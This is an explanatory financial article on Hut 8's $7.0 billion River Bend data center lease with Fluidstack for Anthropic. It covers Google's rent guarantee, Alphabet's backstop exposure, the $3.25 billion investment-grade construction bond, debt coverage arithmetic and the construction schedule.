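# The River Bend data center lease: Hut 8, Fluidstack, Anthropic and Google

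## The lease: who signed it and what it commits them to

The River Bend lease is a 15-year contract for space and power in a data center that Hut 8, a company with roots in bitcoin mining, is building in Louisiana. The tenant, a cloud operator called Fluidstack, will run computers there for Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models. Google has promised to pay the rent if Fluidstack does not. Hut 8 (2025) announced the lease on 17 December 2025 and valued it at $7.0 billion.

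Leases of this kind are sized by electrical power rather than floor area, because power limits how many AI chips a building can run. Fluidstack is renting 245 megawatts (MW) of IT capacity, which is the power available to the computers. To support it, Hut 8 has secured 330 MW of utility capacity, which is the power the grid supplies to the whole site, including cooling and losses. That is about 1.35 MW from the grid for each megawatt of computing.

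### The four companies

Hut 8, based in Miami, owns the project and will be the landlord. Its move into AI is recent. It put its older mining business into a separate company, American Bitcoin, and River Bend was its first AI data center deal, according to BitcoinMiningStock's *Hut 8 Corp. Q4 FY2025 Earnings Call*. The same summary reports 2025 revenue of $235.1 million and a net loss of $248 million, so the River Bend rent is roughly thirty times that year's revenue. Outside the industry, Hut 8 is better known for its political ties. Hawkins (2026), in *Hut 8 donated to Gov. Landry's PAC months before Louisiana data center*, describes it as the Trump brothers' partner in a bitcoin mining venture.

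In May 2026 Hut 8 signed another lease, worth at least $9.8 billion, at its Beacon Point campus in Texas with a tenant it declined to name, according to Bloomberg Law's *Hut 8 to Lease Texas AI Data Center* (2026). On 1 December 2026 Hut 8 (2026) announced a further lease, worth $7.2 billion over 18 years, with "a developer of frontier AI models".

Fluidstack rents the building and operates the clusters, large groups of chips linked to work as one machine. There is little public information about the company. Sacra's *Fluidstack Anchors Anthropic Data Centers* describes its shift from reselling time on graphics chips to building private clouds for AI laboratories, and mentions other projects for Anthropic in Texas and New York.

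Anthropic will use the clusters to train and run its models. It rents most of its computing capacity. According to Global Data Center Hub (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*, it spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by 30 June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Fluidstack signed the River Bend lease, but Anthropic sometimes signs for a building itself. Skibell (2026), in *Bitcoin miner bets on AI with $19B deal in Kentucky*, reported a 20-year lease between Anthropic and TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner.

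Google supplies Anthropic with computing and also invests in it. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to Google at no less than $121.3 billion, owed whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity. Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets, according to the IPO filing documents covered in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). At River Bend, Google is also a guarantor. It has promised to pay the tenant's obligations if the tenant does not, an arrangement called a "backstop".

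Hut 8 leases the building to Fluidstack, which uses it to provide computing to Anthropic. Payments should run the other way, from Anthropic to Fluidstack to Hut 8. But being the end user does not by itself make Anthropic liable for the rent. Hut 8's lease release does not mention Anthropic and describes a contract between Hut 8 and Fluidstack, backed by Google. Anthropic appears in a second release from the same day, in which Hut 8 (2025) announced a "partnership" with Anthropic and Fluidstack. In that release, James Bradbury, Anthropic's head of compute, called the deal an expansion of Anthropic's existing work with Fluidstack.

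### The site and its power

River Bend is in St. Francisville, in West Feliciana Parish. The law firm King & Spalding (2025) advised Hut 8 on the contract to design and build it. The parties signed that contract on 16 December 2025, the day before the lease announcement, though some site work had begun months earlier. Entergy Louisiana, the local electric utility, is to supply the 330 MW.

State officials put the investment in the first phase at up to $10 billion. Louisiana Economic Development's *Hut 8 Selects Southeast Louisiana* gives Hut 8's estimate of about 1,000 construction workers at the peak and at least 75 permanent jobs, and adds the state agency's own estimate of 193 indirect jobs. Hut 8 expects to use a state and local sales tax rebate on data center equipment. The larger benefit for the parish may be revenue. Parish president Kenny Havard expects $90 million a year, according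 to 10/12 Industry Report's *Hut 8 lands a massive partnership for its West Feliciana data center*. Havard also said the site would use little water by the industry's standards because its system recirculates it.

### What Fluidstack owes

The contract is a triple-net lease, meaning that the tenant pays property tax, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. Running costs that the landlord bills to the tenant, such as electricity, are called pass-through costs. On a call with investors, Hut 8's chief executive, Asher Genoot, put them at about $2 billion, according to New Project Media's *JP Morgan, Goldman Sachs to back Hut 8’s Louisiana data center*. This is in addition to the $7.0 billion.

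The lease has a base term of 15 years, during which rent rises by 3% a year regardless of inflation. The tenant can then renew up to three times, for five years each. Hut 8 puts the contract's value at about $17.7 billion if the tenant uses all three options, but the tenant isn't committed to the extra $10.7 billion unless it renews.

Hut 8's lease release has totals and averages but no year-by-year schedule of rent. A rough one is easy to work out. Suppose, as an illustration, that the whole $7.0 billion is base rent and that all 245 MW start paying on the same day. If the first year's rent is R, then 15 years of rent growing at 3% add up to

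R × (1.03¹⁵ − 1) / 0.03, or about 18.6 × R.

Setting that equal to $7.0 billion gives a first-year rent of about $376 million, rising to about $569 million by year 15. The average is $467 million a year, or about $1.9 million per megawatt of IT capacity. The actual first-year rent will differ because Hut 8 plans to open the data halls in stages during 2027.

If rent grew at the same 3% a year for 30 years, it would total about $17.9 billion, close to the stated $17.7 billion. The stated figure therefore seems to assume little more than the same rent increases continuing through the renewals. It also overstates the lease's value because it adds dollars from the late 2020s to dollars from the 2050s without adjusting for inflation. In the illustration, the rent in year 30 is about $887 million, more than twice the rent in year 1. If prices in general also rose by 3% a year, the $7.0 billion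 for the base term alone would be worth about $5.6 billion in first-year dollars.

Of the $7.0 billion in rent, Hut 8 expects to keep $6.9 billion as net operating income (NOI), an average of $454 million a year. NOI is rent less the property costs that the landlord cannot bill on, before overheads, depreciation and interest. The margin is so high because a triple-net lease leaves the landlord with hardly any such costs. It is not profit. Hut 8 still has to pay for the building and service the construction loan, and its own release warns investors that the measure leaves out expenses with "real economic effect". (The two NOI figures do not quite agree, either: 15 years at $454 million make $6.8 billion. The staggered opening of the data halls may account for the difference, but Hut 8 does not explain it.)

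As of December 2025, Hut 8 and Fluidstack expected to sign a separate agreement for running the data center day to day, with Google providing a further backstop for the payments under it.

### From 245 MW to 2,295 MW

In the partnership release, Hut 8 describes delivering "at least 245 megawatts (MW) and up to 2,295 MW" for Anthropic. The upper figure is much larger than the one in the lease release and has three parts.

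| Capacity | Where | What the parties have agreed |
|---|---|---|
| 245 MW of IT capacity | River Bend | A signed 15-year lease |
| Up to 1,000 MW of IT capacity | River Bend | A right of first offer, if the site gets more power |
| Up to 1,050 MW, measure not stated | Other Hut 8 sites | Hut 8 and Anthropic "may" develop it together |

Only the 245 MW, about 11% of the total, is under contract.

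A right of first offer entitles its holder to be offered future capacity before others are, with no duty to take it. A right of first refusal is stricter for the landlord, who must let the holder match the terms agreed with any other tenant before leasing to that tenant. Few companies like to negotiate a deal that someone else can take over. Hut 8 told investors that it had avoided this drawback, according to New Project Media.

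Accounts differ on who holds the right. New Project Media and 10/12 Industry Report say Anthropic does, while Hut 8's lease release and a later Hut 8 release both name Fluidstack. Hut 8's wording is the better guide because Hut 8 granted the right. The later release also leaves the 1,000 MW out of a count of Hut 8's development pipeline, which is sensible because that capacity has neither power nor a tenant.

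The 2,295 MW total is also imprecise. Hut 8 calls it "utility capacity", but the first 245 MW and the next 1,000 MW are IT capacity. The first phase alone would be 330 MW if counted as utility capacity.

The labelling matters because it affects whether the expansion could happen at the advertised size. Hut 8 says that the grid supply could grow by up to 1,000 MW of utility capacity. At the first phase's ratio of grid power to computing, that would support only about 740 MW of IT capacity, short of the 1,000 MW under the right of first offer. Supplying the full 1,000 MW of IT capacity would take nearly 1,350 MW from the grid, or a more efficient design. Louisiana Economic Development is more cautious and describes a site that could scale "to up to 1,000 MW of utility capacity", which reads as a total rather than an addition. If so, 670 MW would be left for expansion, enough for about 500 MW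 of IT capacity.

The third part is the least definite. It is up to 1,050 MW at other sites in Hut 8's pipeline. The two companies "may" study and build this capacity together, and Hut 8 calls it "optional". The partnership release lists no sites, dates or prices for it.

### What the rent does not buy

Fluidstack's rent pays for a building with power and cooling. The chips are a separate and probably larger expense. On the investor call, Hut 8 estimated construction at $9 million to $11 million per megawatt, or about $2.45 billion for the first phase at the midpoint. Louisiana Economic Development's figure of up to $10 billion is about four times as much. The agency does not break that figure down beyond noting that it includes Hut 8's own investment, but computing equipment is the most likely explanation for the bulk of the difference.

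Anthropic appears to be renting chips under other contracts. In June 2026 Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* described a debt deal of roughly $36 billion, arranged by the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone, in which a special-purpose company would buy Google's AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), and lease them to Anthropic. The chips would reportedly go to data centers in New York, Texas, Louisiana and Indiana. River Bend could be the Louisiana site, but the account does not name it, and at the time nobody had publicly confirmed that the deal had closed. By October Rijo was reporting on $42 billion of notes from the chip company Broadcom that pay Anthropic's chip rent, with 9% interest that compounds instead of being due in cash. None of this money goes to Hut 8 or counts toward the $7.0 billion.

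### What the public filings leave out

Hut 8 reported the lease to the US Securities and Exchange Commission on the day of the announcement. Hut 8's *Form 8-K* (2025) is more exact than the press releases about the tenant and the guarantor. It identifies the tenant as "a subsidiary of Fluidstack Ltd." and the guarantor as Google LLC, which backs all rent and "certain other financial obligations". Hut 8 attached the press release about the lease and an investor presentation to the filing, but not the lease itself. The press releases don't include the clauses that would matter most in a dispute either, such as what happens if Hut 8 delivers late or whether the tenant can leave early.

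The largest omission from Hut 8's releases is the terms of the contract between Fluidstack and Anthropic: what Anthropic will pay, for how long, and whether it must pay for computing it does not use. Those terms determine how much risk Fluidstack carries. If Anthropic has committed for the full 15 years at a price that covers the rent, Fluidstack is mostly passing Anthropic's payments on to the landlord. If the commitment is shorter, Fluidstack's subsidiary would have to find another customer for 245 MW of computing or keep paying a rent that rises every year for space that earns nothing.

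## Google's guarantee of the rent

Because Google backstops the rent, Hut 8 does not have to rely on Fluidstack's finances alone. It should receive rent for 15 years even if the building has no customers. Google's guarantee ends with the base term, and Hut 8 does not describe one for the renewal periods.

### What Google promised to pay

The backstop covers about $2 billion of pass-through costs as well as the rent, so Genoot put its total value at about $9 billion, according to New Project Media. Press reports often count only the rent. For example, The Next Web's *Google has promised to pay $44bn of rent* lists River Bend at $7 billion.

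The lease sets the rent in advance, but Genoot's $2 billion figure is a forecast, because electricity prices and tax bills will change over 15 years. It averages about $133 million a year, or roughly $46 per megawatt-hour if the site drew its full 330 MW around the clock and none of the money went to tax or insurance. Hut 8 does not mention a cap on these costs in its filing or its lease release, so Google's bill could be higher than Genoot's figure. The further backstop that Hut 8 expected for the operations contract would add to the bill.

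Lenders value Google's guarantee highly because its parent, Alphabet, has an AA+ credit rating from S&P, one step below the highest. The law firm Clifford Chance (2026) describes the rating of a data center bond as "in substance, a rating of the underlying data center lease", and says the tenant and the guarantee limit how high that rating can be. S&P and Fitch rated the bonds that finance River Bend BBB−, which is investment grade, according to The Energy Mag's *Hut 8 Raises $3.25 Billion Debt at 6.192%* (2026).

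Google's guarantee protects Hut 8 if the tenant does not pay rent, but it does not cover the lenders' risk that Hut 8 fails to finish the data center. If Hut 8 ran out of money halfway through construction, there would be no finished space to charge rent for.

### If Fluidstack stops paying

If Fluidstack's subsidiary missed its payments, Google would owe Hut 8 the rent and the pass-through costs. Google would then have to decide what to do with the data center it was paying for.

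Alphabet can take over the lease and use the space itself, or sublet it to another company, according to its quarterly report for June 2026, *GOOG 10 Q Q2 2026* (2026). It could also pass the space to its own cloud customers, according to Sina Finance's *Google cleverly uses Wall Street financing methods to expand chip sales* (2026). Alphabet describes these rights for its data center guarantees as a group, and Hut 8 has not published the River Bend agreement, so the details there may differ.

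Alphabet can end a guarantee under certain conditions, or after a set period, by making a termination payment, and it may recover some of the payment in cash or equity. Sina Finance, citing two people familiar with the terms, reported that the payment is large and goes to the creditors who bought bonds relying on the guarantee. In return, Google would receive a stake in the project based on its payment as a share of the project's total cost.

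The cost of a default to Google would depend on its cause. If Fluidstack failed while Anthropic still wanted the computing capacity, Google could take over the lease and continue serving Anthropic. If Anthropic stopped paying, Fluidstack would lose its customer and Google would have to find a new one. When Alphabet assesses a guarantee, it therefore also considers whether the end customer might default, according to Sina Finance.

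The amount at stake falls as Fluidstack pays its rent. On the illustrative rent schedule from the previous section, the figures are:

| Years of rent paid | Paid so far | Rent still to come |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $7.0 billion |
| 5 | $2.0 billion | $5.0 billion |
| 10 | $4.3 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 15 | $7.0 billion | $0 |

The decline is slow at first. After five years, a third of the term is over, but Fluidstack has paid only 29% of the total rent because the annual rent is higher in later years.

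Google would be unlikely to lose the whole $5.0 billion if Fluidstack defaulted at that point. Say the space stands empty for a year and Google then sublets it for 80% of the rent. Google pays about $436 million for the empty year and about $913 million over the remaining nine, or $1.35 billion in all, plus whatever pass-through costs the new tenant does not cover. (The year's vacancy and the 80% are arbitrary. In a bad market both could be much worse.)

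### How River Bend differs from the TeraWulf and Cipher deals

Google's first two guarantees of this kind also supported Fluidstack leases with bitcoin miners. The first was for TeraWulf, in the summer of 2025. Google backed $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations and received warrants for about 14% of TeraWulf, according to the miner's law firm, Paul, Weiss. A warrant is a right to buy shares from a company at a set price, so it gains value if the share price rises. Using it dilutes the existing shareholders. The second guarantee, on 25 September 2025, was for Cipher Mining, now Cipher Digital. It covered $1.4 billion, and Google received the right to buy 5.4% of Cipher's shares, according to Bloomberg's *Google Backs Crypto Miner Deal In Rush for AI Data Centers* (2025).

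| Developer | Contract with Fluidstack | Google's guarantee | Google's warrants |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeraWulf | $6.7 billion over 10 years | $3.2 billion | About 14% |
| Cipher | $3 billion over 10 years | $1.4 billion | 5.4% |
| Hut 8 | $7.0 billion over 15 years | $7.0 billion, plus about $2 billion of pass-through costs | None reported |

Google guarantees the whole contract at River Bend, whereas it covered a little under half at TeraWulf and Cipher. The size of those earlier guarantees seems to have been based on the miners' borrowing rather than the rent. TeraWulf went on to raise $3.2 billion of debt for its project, and Cipher raised $1.4 billion. Even with a partial guarantee, TeraWulf's debt sale drew more than $10 billion of orders, according to Bloomberg's *‘Google Backstop’ Adds New Twist to Data Center Financing Frenzy* (2025), although Moody's and Fitch both rated the debt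 as junk.

Google guaranteed more for Hut 8 than in its other deals of this kind, apparently for less in return. Sina Finance reported that Hut 8 was the only company at the time that had not granted Google warrants, and that people close to the deals did not expect Google to repeat the arrangement. Hut 8's filing and its press release on the lease mention neither warrants nor a fee, which is consistent with that report. The absence of warrants benefits Hut 8's shareholders, because they keep all of any rise in the company's value.

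The contracts may also treat construction delays differently, but the evidence is weak. Sina Finance, citing Fitch documents, reported that neither party at River Bend may "waive performance obligations" if construction runs very late, whereas delay can end the TeraWulf and Cipher contracts. The article is a translation that does not make clear which two parties it means, and "waive" may mean "walk away from". This most likely means that Fluidstack cannot cancel the lease if the building is late. A delay would then postpone the rent without ending it, which would benefit bondholders. Even then, it is unclear whether anybody would owe rent before the data halls were ready. Settling these questions would require Fitch's original wording or the lease.

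Lenders care about this because such projects run a serious risk of delay. Fitch rated Cipher's notes BB−, three steps below River Bend's rating, citing "elevated completion risk" that came mainly from the tight schedule, according to Blockspace's *Credit agency Fitch rates Cipher Mining’s $1.4 billion secured notes at ‘BB-‘* (2025).

### Why Google takes the risk

Google reportedly guarantees the rent to help sell its TPU chips. It has long rented out TPUs through its own cloud service and now wants them in other companies' data centers as an alternative to Nvidia's chips. Former bitcoin miners have sites with plenty of electricity, but their credit is weak. Google's guarantee lets them borrow more cheaply and build sooner. In most of these deals, according to Sina Finance, Fluidstack rents the new building, fills it with TPUs and supplies the computing to Anthropic.

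Two people with knowledge of Google's planning told reporters that, by the company's internal calculations, long-term TPU revenue would more than cover the potential cost of the guarantees. Google has not published those calculations, so outsiders can't check what default rate it assumed.

Projects with Google's backing borrow at a median of 7.1%, against 9.3% for cloud operators that rely on Nvidia chips, according to *Financial Times* figures in The Decoder's *Google moves billions in Anthropic chip risk off its balance sheet*. The difference saves a developer $22 million a year on every $1 billion it borrows. Some of it may reflect other differences between the projects, but it is large enough to influence which chips a new data center uses. The guarantees cover only the buildings, and Anthropic's TPUs are financed separately.

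River Bend fits this pattern, but no one has officially confirmed that it will hold TPUs. Hut 8 does not mention them in its filing or its press release about the lease, and Alphabet does not name the developers or tenants its guarantees cover. The claim rests on press reports, which list Hut 8 among the companies whose sites will house Google's chips. It is probably right, given that Anthropic is the end user and Google is the guarantor.

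### Alphabet's growing total

Google's guarantee for River Bend is one of about ten. Alphabet reports their combined maximum, which is the amount it would pay if every tenant defaulted and it recovered nothing. The earliest figure below comes from Alphabet's *GOOG 10 Q Q3 2025* (2025), and the others come from its June 2026 report.

| Date | Maximum exposure | Liability on the balance sheet |
|---|---|---|
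| 30 September 2025 | $6.5 billion | Not material |
| 31 December 2025 | $16.9 billion | $69 million |
| 30 June 2026 | $43.8 billion | $815 million |

By 30 September 2026 the maximum had reached $48.0 billion, according to *Alphabet's data center backstops nearly triple to $48B* (Sean, 2026). Alphabet had also promised $27.7 billion of guarantees it had not yet signed, including $10.0 billion for Crux AI, its computing venture with Blackstone.

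River Bend probably explains most of the increase in late 2025. The total rose by $10.4 billion in the quarter when Hut 8 signed its lease, and Genoot valued the River Bend guarantee at about $9 billion. The longest guarantees also went from 10 years in Alphabet's September 2025 report to 15 years, the length of Hut 8's base term, in its June 2026 report.

The balance sheet shows much less than the maximum because Alphabet records the guarantees at fair value. It treats them as credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether somebody else pays a debt, and values them using models that include the chance of default and the value of its own rights, such as the right to sublet. At the end of June 2026, the recorded value was 1.9% of the maximum.

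That liability grew by $746 million in the first half of 2026. Alphabet reported a loss of only $77 million on its credit derivatives over the same six months, so most of the growth seems to have come from new guarantees, and the outlook for the old ones seems to have changed little.

According to a person familiar with Google's planning cited by Sina Finance, none of the guarantees was in effect in July 2026 because all the sites were unfinished. This is compatible with Alphabet's figures, which include the guarantees it has signed, although it can't owe a tenant's rent until that rent is due. Hut 8 planned to finish the first data hall at River Bend in the second quarter of 2027.

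The same source put the guaranteed projects at 2.4 gigawatts in total. River Bend would be about a tenth of that capacity, but by Genoot's figure it made up about a fifth of the June maximum. The guarantee is expensive for a project of this size because it lasts 15 years and covers the full rent.

### How much Google could lose

Analysts disagree about how seriously to take the maximum. Jordan Chalfin, head of technology research at the credit research firm CreditSights, told reporters that it is a theoretical upper limit and that Google has several ways to reduce the real risk. There is a good case for this view, since Google needs data centers anyway. By the end of September 2026, it had signed $130.5 billion of leases for its own use that had not yet started, according to Sean. If Fluidstack defaulted while space was scarce, Google might want the building.

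David Gonzales and Alastair Drake, analysts at the rating agency Moody's, were more worried about what company accounts leave out. "The accounting liability is unlikely to reflect certain plausible future scenarios," they wrote, in a passage that The Next Web quoted. They were discussing the large technology companies' own leases and a different type of guarantee from Google's backstops, in which a tenant promises to make up the difference if a building loses too much value. A company can leave that promise off its balance sheet if it judges a payout improbable. Alphabet does record something for its backstops, so the criticism applies to it less directly.

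It still applies in part, because fair value is an average over many outcomes. The $815 million is far too much if no tenant defaults, but it may be too little if one large tenant does, because the hypothetical River Bend default above would alone cost $1.35 billion.

Trouble at Anthropic could also trigger several guarantees at once, because it is the end user at most of these sites. It would hurt Google as Anthropic's investor and supplier too. Anthropic accounted for more than 40% of Google Cloud's committed future revenue, according to an earlier report from The Information summarized by The Decoder. And if Anthropic's troubles were part of a wider slump in AI, few other companies would want the empty space. Alphabet warns in the *item1a risk factors* of its 2025 annual report that a downturn could leave it with "excess capacity that we cannot easily redeploy". Google's right to reuse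 or sublet River Bend would therefore be worth least in a slump, when Google is most likely to need it.

The US Federal Reserve has raised a similar concern about the industry as a whole. In November 2026 it warned that the largest technology firms "may absorb losses in the event of a future downturn" through such commitments, as quoted in *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). However, Cape Fear Advisors added up the filings of seven firms and found that guarantees for other companies made up only about 4% of their roughly $3.18 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments.

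There is little doubt that Google could pay, which is what matters to Hut 8 and its lenders. Alphabet's operations brought in more than $185 billion of cash in the year to June 2026. The entire $48.0 billion would be about a quarter of that and would fall due over as long as 15 years. A wave of defaults would be expensive for Alphabet's shareholders, but it would probably not stop the rent at River Bend.

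## How shareholders and bond buyers responded

With Google's guarantee in place, investors still had to judge whether Hut 8 could finish the building. Shareholders reacted within hours of the announcement. Bond buyers lent the project $3.25 billion in April 2026, while it was still under construction.

### The share price

Hut 8's shares rose by more than 24% before the market opened on 17 December 2025, according to Asianet Newsable, but press accounts put the rise over the whole day at nearly 9%. Few shares trade before the market opens, so early prices are a poor guide to what the wider market will pay.

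Hut 8's shares fell by as much as 13% in November 2025, after record quarterly results, because the company still had no confirmed tenant for River Bend. Mark Palmer, an analyst at Benchmark Equity Research, called the selloff "short-sighted and unwarranted", according to TodayOnChain. He thought traders had bet on an announcement that Hut 8 never promised, and that demand for AI sites was strong enough for the company to wait for a better deal.

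The lease supports Palmer's argument, since Google's guarantee was more generous than the ones behind the TeraWulf and Cipher deals. Waiting was also fairly cheap. Genoot later said in Hut 8's *HUT Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) that the company had put in only 2.5% of the total investment before the tenant signed. But the schedule slipped. In November Genoot expected operations to begin in late 2026, and a month later the target for the first data hall was the second quarter of 2027.

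The main argument against the shares is that Hut 8 has never built anything like River Bend. In August 2026 its new head of investor relations, Mark Eidelman, told Genoot that he heard this concern most from investors, according to the call transcript from Hut 8 (2026). Genoot replied that the company had repeatedly brought industrial-scale sites into service, and he had earlier put its record at about one gigawatt of energy infrastructure. That experience is relevant to power supply, but less so to cooling and backup systems, where AI tenants are more demanding than bitcoin miners.

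Hut 8's share price rose more than 1,000%, from $6.77 in February 2024, when Genoot became chief executive, to above $74 by early May 2026. The River Bend lease can explain only part of that rise, since Hut 8 also restructured its bitcoin business and signed another large lease in the same period.

### From a bank loan to a bond

In December 2025 Hut 8 planned to pay for construction with a loan from JP Morgan and Goldman Sachs. The interest rate would be SOFR, the standard benchmark for dollar loans, plus a margin. Hut 8 negotiated a larger loan over the following months, then decided on a bond instead.

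| | December loan plan | Later loan plan | April 2026 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of project cost | Up to 85% | About 90% | About 95% |
| Interest rate | SOFR + 2.25 points (about 5.5% in all) | SOFR + 2.40 points | 6.192%, fixed |
| Amount | About $2.08 billion | Not stated | $3.25 billion |

In December, Hut 8's chief financial officer, Sean Glennan, had argued against high-yield bonds, partly because a company pays interest on the whole sum from the first day, whereas it can draw a bank loan as it needs the money. His example was a $2.5 billion bond at 7%, which would cost $175 million a year, according to New Project Media. Hut 8 later changed its mind, and it pays about $201 million a year on the bond it sold, also with interest on the whole sum from the first day. Glennan told investors in May that interest earned on the unspent money would offset much of this cost during construction.

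In return for paying a higher rate, Hut 8 got longer to repay. Genoot said many comparable financings last three to five years, after which the developer has to borrow again at the market rate. The River Bend bond runs for 16.5 years, and the rent should repay all of it by November 2042. If the loan had really cost 5.5%, the bond's higher rate adds about $22 million a year in interest on $3.25 billion. That is a reasonable price for avoiding a refinancing in, say, 2030, when the AI market may look very different.

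The borrower is a subsidiary, Hut 8 DC LLC, and the bondholders have no claim on the parent company. Hut 8 (2026) reported that orders for the bonds well exceeded the amount on offer. The bonds fund 95% of the project's cost, which Milbank (2026), the law firm that advised Hut 8, called the highest share ever for a bond of this kind. At closing, Hut 8 recovered about $184 million it had already spent on the site.

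### Why Hut 8 raised more than the December estimate

Hut 8's estimate of $9 million to $11 million per megawatt implies a building cost of $2.2 billion to $2.7 billion. The bond alone raised more than that, at $3.25 billion. If the bond covers 95% of the project's total cost, that total is about $3.42 billion.

Financing costs explain much of the gap. Interest from the closing date to mid-November 2027 is about $310 million. The bond also pays for debt service reserves, which is money set aside in case the rent falls short. Hut 8 did not give the size of these reserves in its announcement, but half a year of payments would be around $170 million. Subtracting the interest and a reserve of that size leaves about $2.94 billion, or $12 million per megawatt, still about $250 million above the top of the December range.

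Fees, the substation and an allowance for overruns could account for the rest. Genoot repeated the range of $9 million to $11 million in May, so Hut 8 had not publicly raised its estimate. Hut 8 also expects to keep any surplus once the site is operating, but if the contractor's guaranteed maximum price falls in certain ways, the subsidiary must offer to buy back bonds at face value, according to Hut 8's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

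By the same arithmetic, Hut 8 has roughly $355 million at stake. That is the 5% that the bond does not cover, about $171 million, plus the $184 million refund. The total fits the $300 million to $400 million of its own money that Hut 8 had expected to invest.

### Why an unfinished building earned an investment-grade rating

BBB− is the lowest investment-grade rating. Hut 8 described the River Bend bond as the first investment-grade construction bond for a data center project with a single owner. Lenders usually consider a half-built data center riskier than investment grade. Blockspace reported that Cipher's junk-rated bond for its own Fluidstack site, for example, pays 7.125%.

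The lease did much of the work. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) sets out what rating agencies look for, and River Bend has most of it:

- A strong company guarantees the rent, and agrees to do so when the tenant signs. Where the support starts only with the rent, bonds tend to end up with junk ratings.
- The debt is repaid within the base term. Agencies give little or no credit for renewals that the tenant is free to refuse.
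- The triple-net terms and fixed rent increases make the landlord's income predictable.
- The tenant can't leave simply because it no longer wants the space. Genoot told investors in May that Hut 8's leases allow no "termination for convenience".

The construction contract helped too. It makes one engineering firm, Jacobs, responsible for everything from design to final testing, while Vertiv supplies the equipment as a package. King & Spalding (2026) said the contract was key to winning the rating, but the firm negotiated it and so is not a neutral source. A guaranteed maximum price partly protects bondholders from cost overruns, provided Jacobs can absorb them.

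The bond's BBB− rating is eight steps below Alphabet's AA+. Much of that gap probably reflects risks that Google's guarantee does not remove. S&P pointed to construction, the reliance on a single tenant and the need to open on schedule, according to The Energy Mag. S&P's outlook for the bond was positive, while Fitch's was stable. Genoot said that S&P expected to raise the rating after construction.

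Investors seem to have treated Google's guarantee as nearly as good as a lease with a highly rated company. About six weeks after River Bend, Hut 8 borrowed for its Beacon Point campus at a rate roughly 0.2 points lower, which saves about $6.5 million a year on $3.25 billion. In Clifford Chance's analysis, the biggest structural difference was that a highly rated company had leased Beacon Point directly, whereas Google only guarantees an unrated tenant, Fluidstack, at River Bend. Clifford Chance warns that timing and construction protections also differed, so the extra interest from having Fluidstack as the tenant could be smaller or larger.

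The bond terms also cover an early end to the lease. If a "Data Center Lease Termination Default" occurs, as defined in the bond contract, the subsidiary must offer to repurchase the bonds at face value. With an empty data center as its only asset, the subsidiary would struggle to raise $3.25 billion. Bondholders would then depend on any termination payment from Google, or on selling the building.

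### Whether the rent covers the debt

Hut 8's subsidiary pays only interest at first. It starts repaying the principal on 15 May 2028 and makes a payment every six months until November 2042, which is 30 payments. If they were all equal, each would be

$3.25 billion × 0.03096 / (1 − 1.03096⁻³⁰), or about $168 million,

where 0.03096 is half the annual interest rate. That makes $336 million a year. Average NOI of $454 million would cover it 1.35 times, which is comfortable. The early years would be tighter because the rent starts low. On the earlier illustrative rent schedule, first-year rent of $376 million would cover the payments only 1.12 times.

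That is close to a threshold in the bond terms. If cover falls below 1.1 after the lease starts, the subsidiary may, but does not have to, redeem enough bonds at face value to bring it back up.

The actual repayment schedule may differ, and there is evidence that it does. The offering materials projected revenue of about $547 million in 2041, while cash left after debt payments never exceeds about $129 million in any year, according to The Energy Mag. Unless tax or other costs take a large share, debt payments in 2041 must therefore be around $418 million or more. Payments that grew by 3% a year along with the rent would come close to this:

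| | Rent | Equal payments | Cover | Rising payments | Cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $376 million | $336 million | 1.12 | $280 million | 1.34 |
| Year 15 | $569 million | $336 million | 1.69 | $424 million | 1.34 |

A rising repayment schedule is safer for the project at the start, when something is most likely to go wrong. But bondholders get their principal back later and depend on Google's guarantee for longer.

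The projections are very attractive for shareholders. The offering materials show more than $100 million a year left over through the early 2030s. Hut 8 has roughly $171 million of its own money still in the project, so it could recover its stake in about two years of full operation, although the bond terms restrict when the subsidiary can pay money out. If the project failed, shareholders' direct loss would be limited because the debt stays with the subsidiary. Bondholders supply nearly all the money and receive a fixed 6.192% interest rate.

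### The schedule and the state of construction

In September 2026, analysts at S&P Global's Visible Alpha still gave the second quarter of 2027 as the target for the first data hall (Verma and Mohanty 2026, *Hut 8 revenue set for sharp AI infrastructure inflection*). The other halls are due later in 2027. Anthropic's quoted date, "early 2027", is slightly earlier.

By May 2026 Hut 8 had signed all its major contracts and ordered all the equipment with long delivery times. Workers began putting up the building's steel frame in early June and the substation's in mid-July. On the August call, Genoot said that the foundations should be complete by the end of the month and that crews were starting to pour the concrete floors. He was pleased with progress, partly because finished foundations would let several crews work at once. In November Hut 8 (2026) said more generally that it had moved its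 contracted projects closer to delivery during the third quarter.

The August report is encouraging, but Hut 8 then had less than eleven months, until the end of June 2027, to enclose the first hall, install power and cooling, and test everything. Much of the equipment comes as a package from Vertiv, which should save time on site. Testing is harder to speed up, and a tenant with billions of dollars of chips to install has good reason to insist on it.

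A delay would be expensive but would not immediately cause the project to fail. Interest costs about $17 million a month, and a month's delay to the whole building would also postpone about $31 million of rent. The first principal payment is due almost a year after the first hall should open, which leaves some slack. But the budget already relies on borrowed money to pay interest. The offering materials projected $171 million of revenue in what appears to be 2027, less than that year's $201 million interest bill.

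### Hut 8's results before the rent arrives

River Bend will bring in no rent in 2026, so Hut 8 still depends mainly on bitcoin for income. In the first quarter, its revenue was $71 million, more than three times the figure a year earlier but down from about $83 million in the record third quarter of 2025. It lost $253.1 million in the first quarter, mostly because its bitcoin holdings fell in value. By the third quarter it was back in profit, earning $0.98 a share when analysts had expected a loss of $0.72 (Lincoln, 2026, *Hut 8 (NASDAQ:HUT) Posts Quarterly Earnings Results, Beats Estimates By $1.70 EPS*). These swings make quarterly profit a poor measure of how the data center business is doing.

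Hut 8 sold its gas power plants in February, and analysts expected its power revenue to fall by 61% in 2026. They also expected revenue from the segment that will eventually include River Bend to fall by half, to $5 million. But they expected growth in mining and computing to raise the company's total revenue by 27%, to $299 million.

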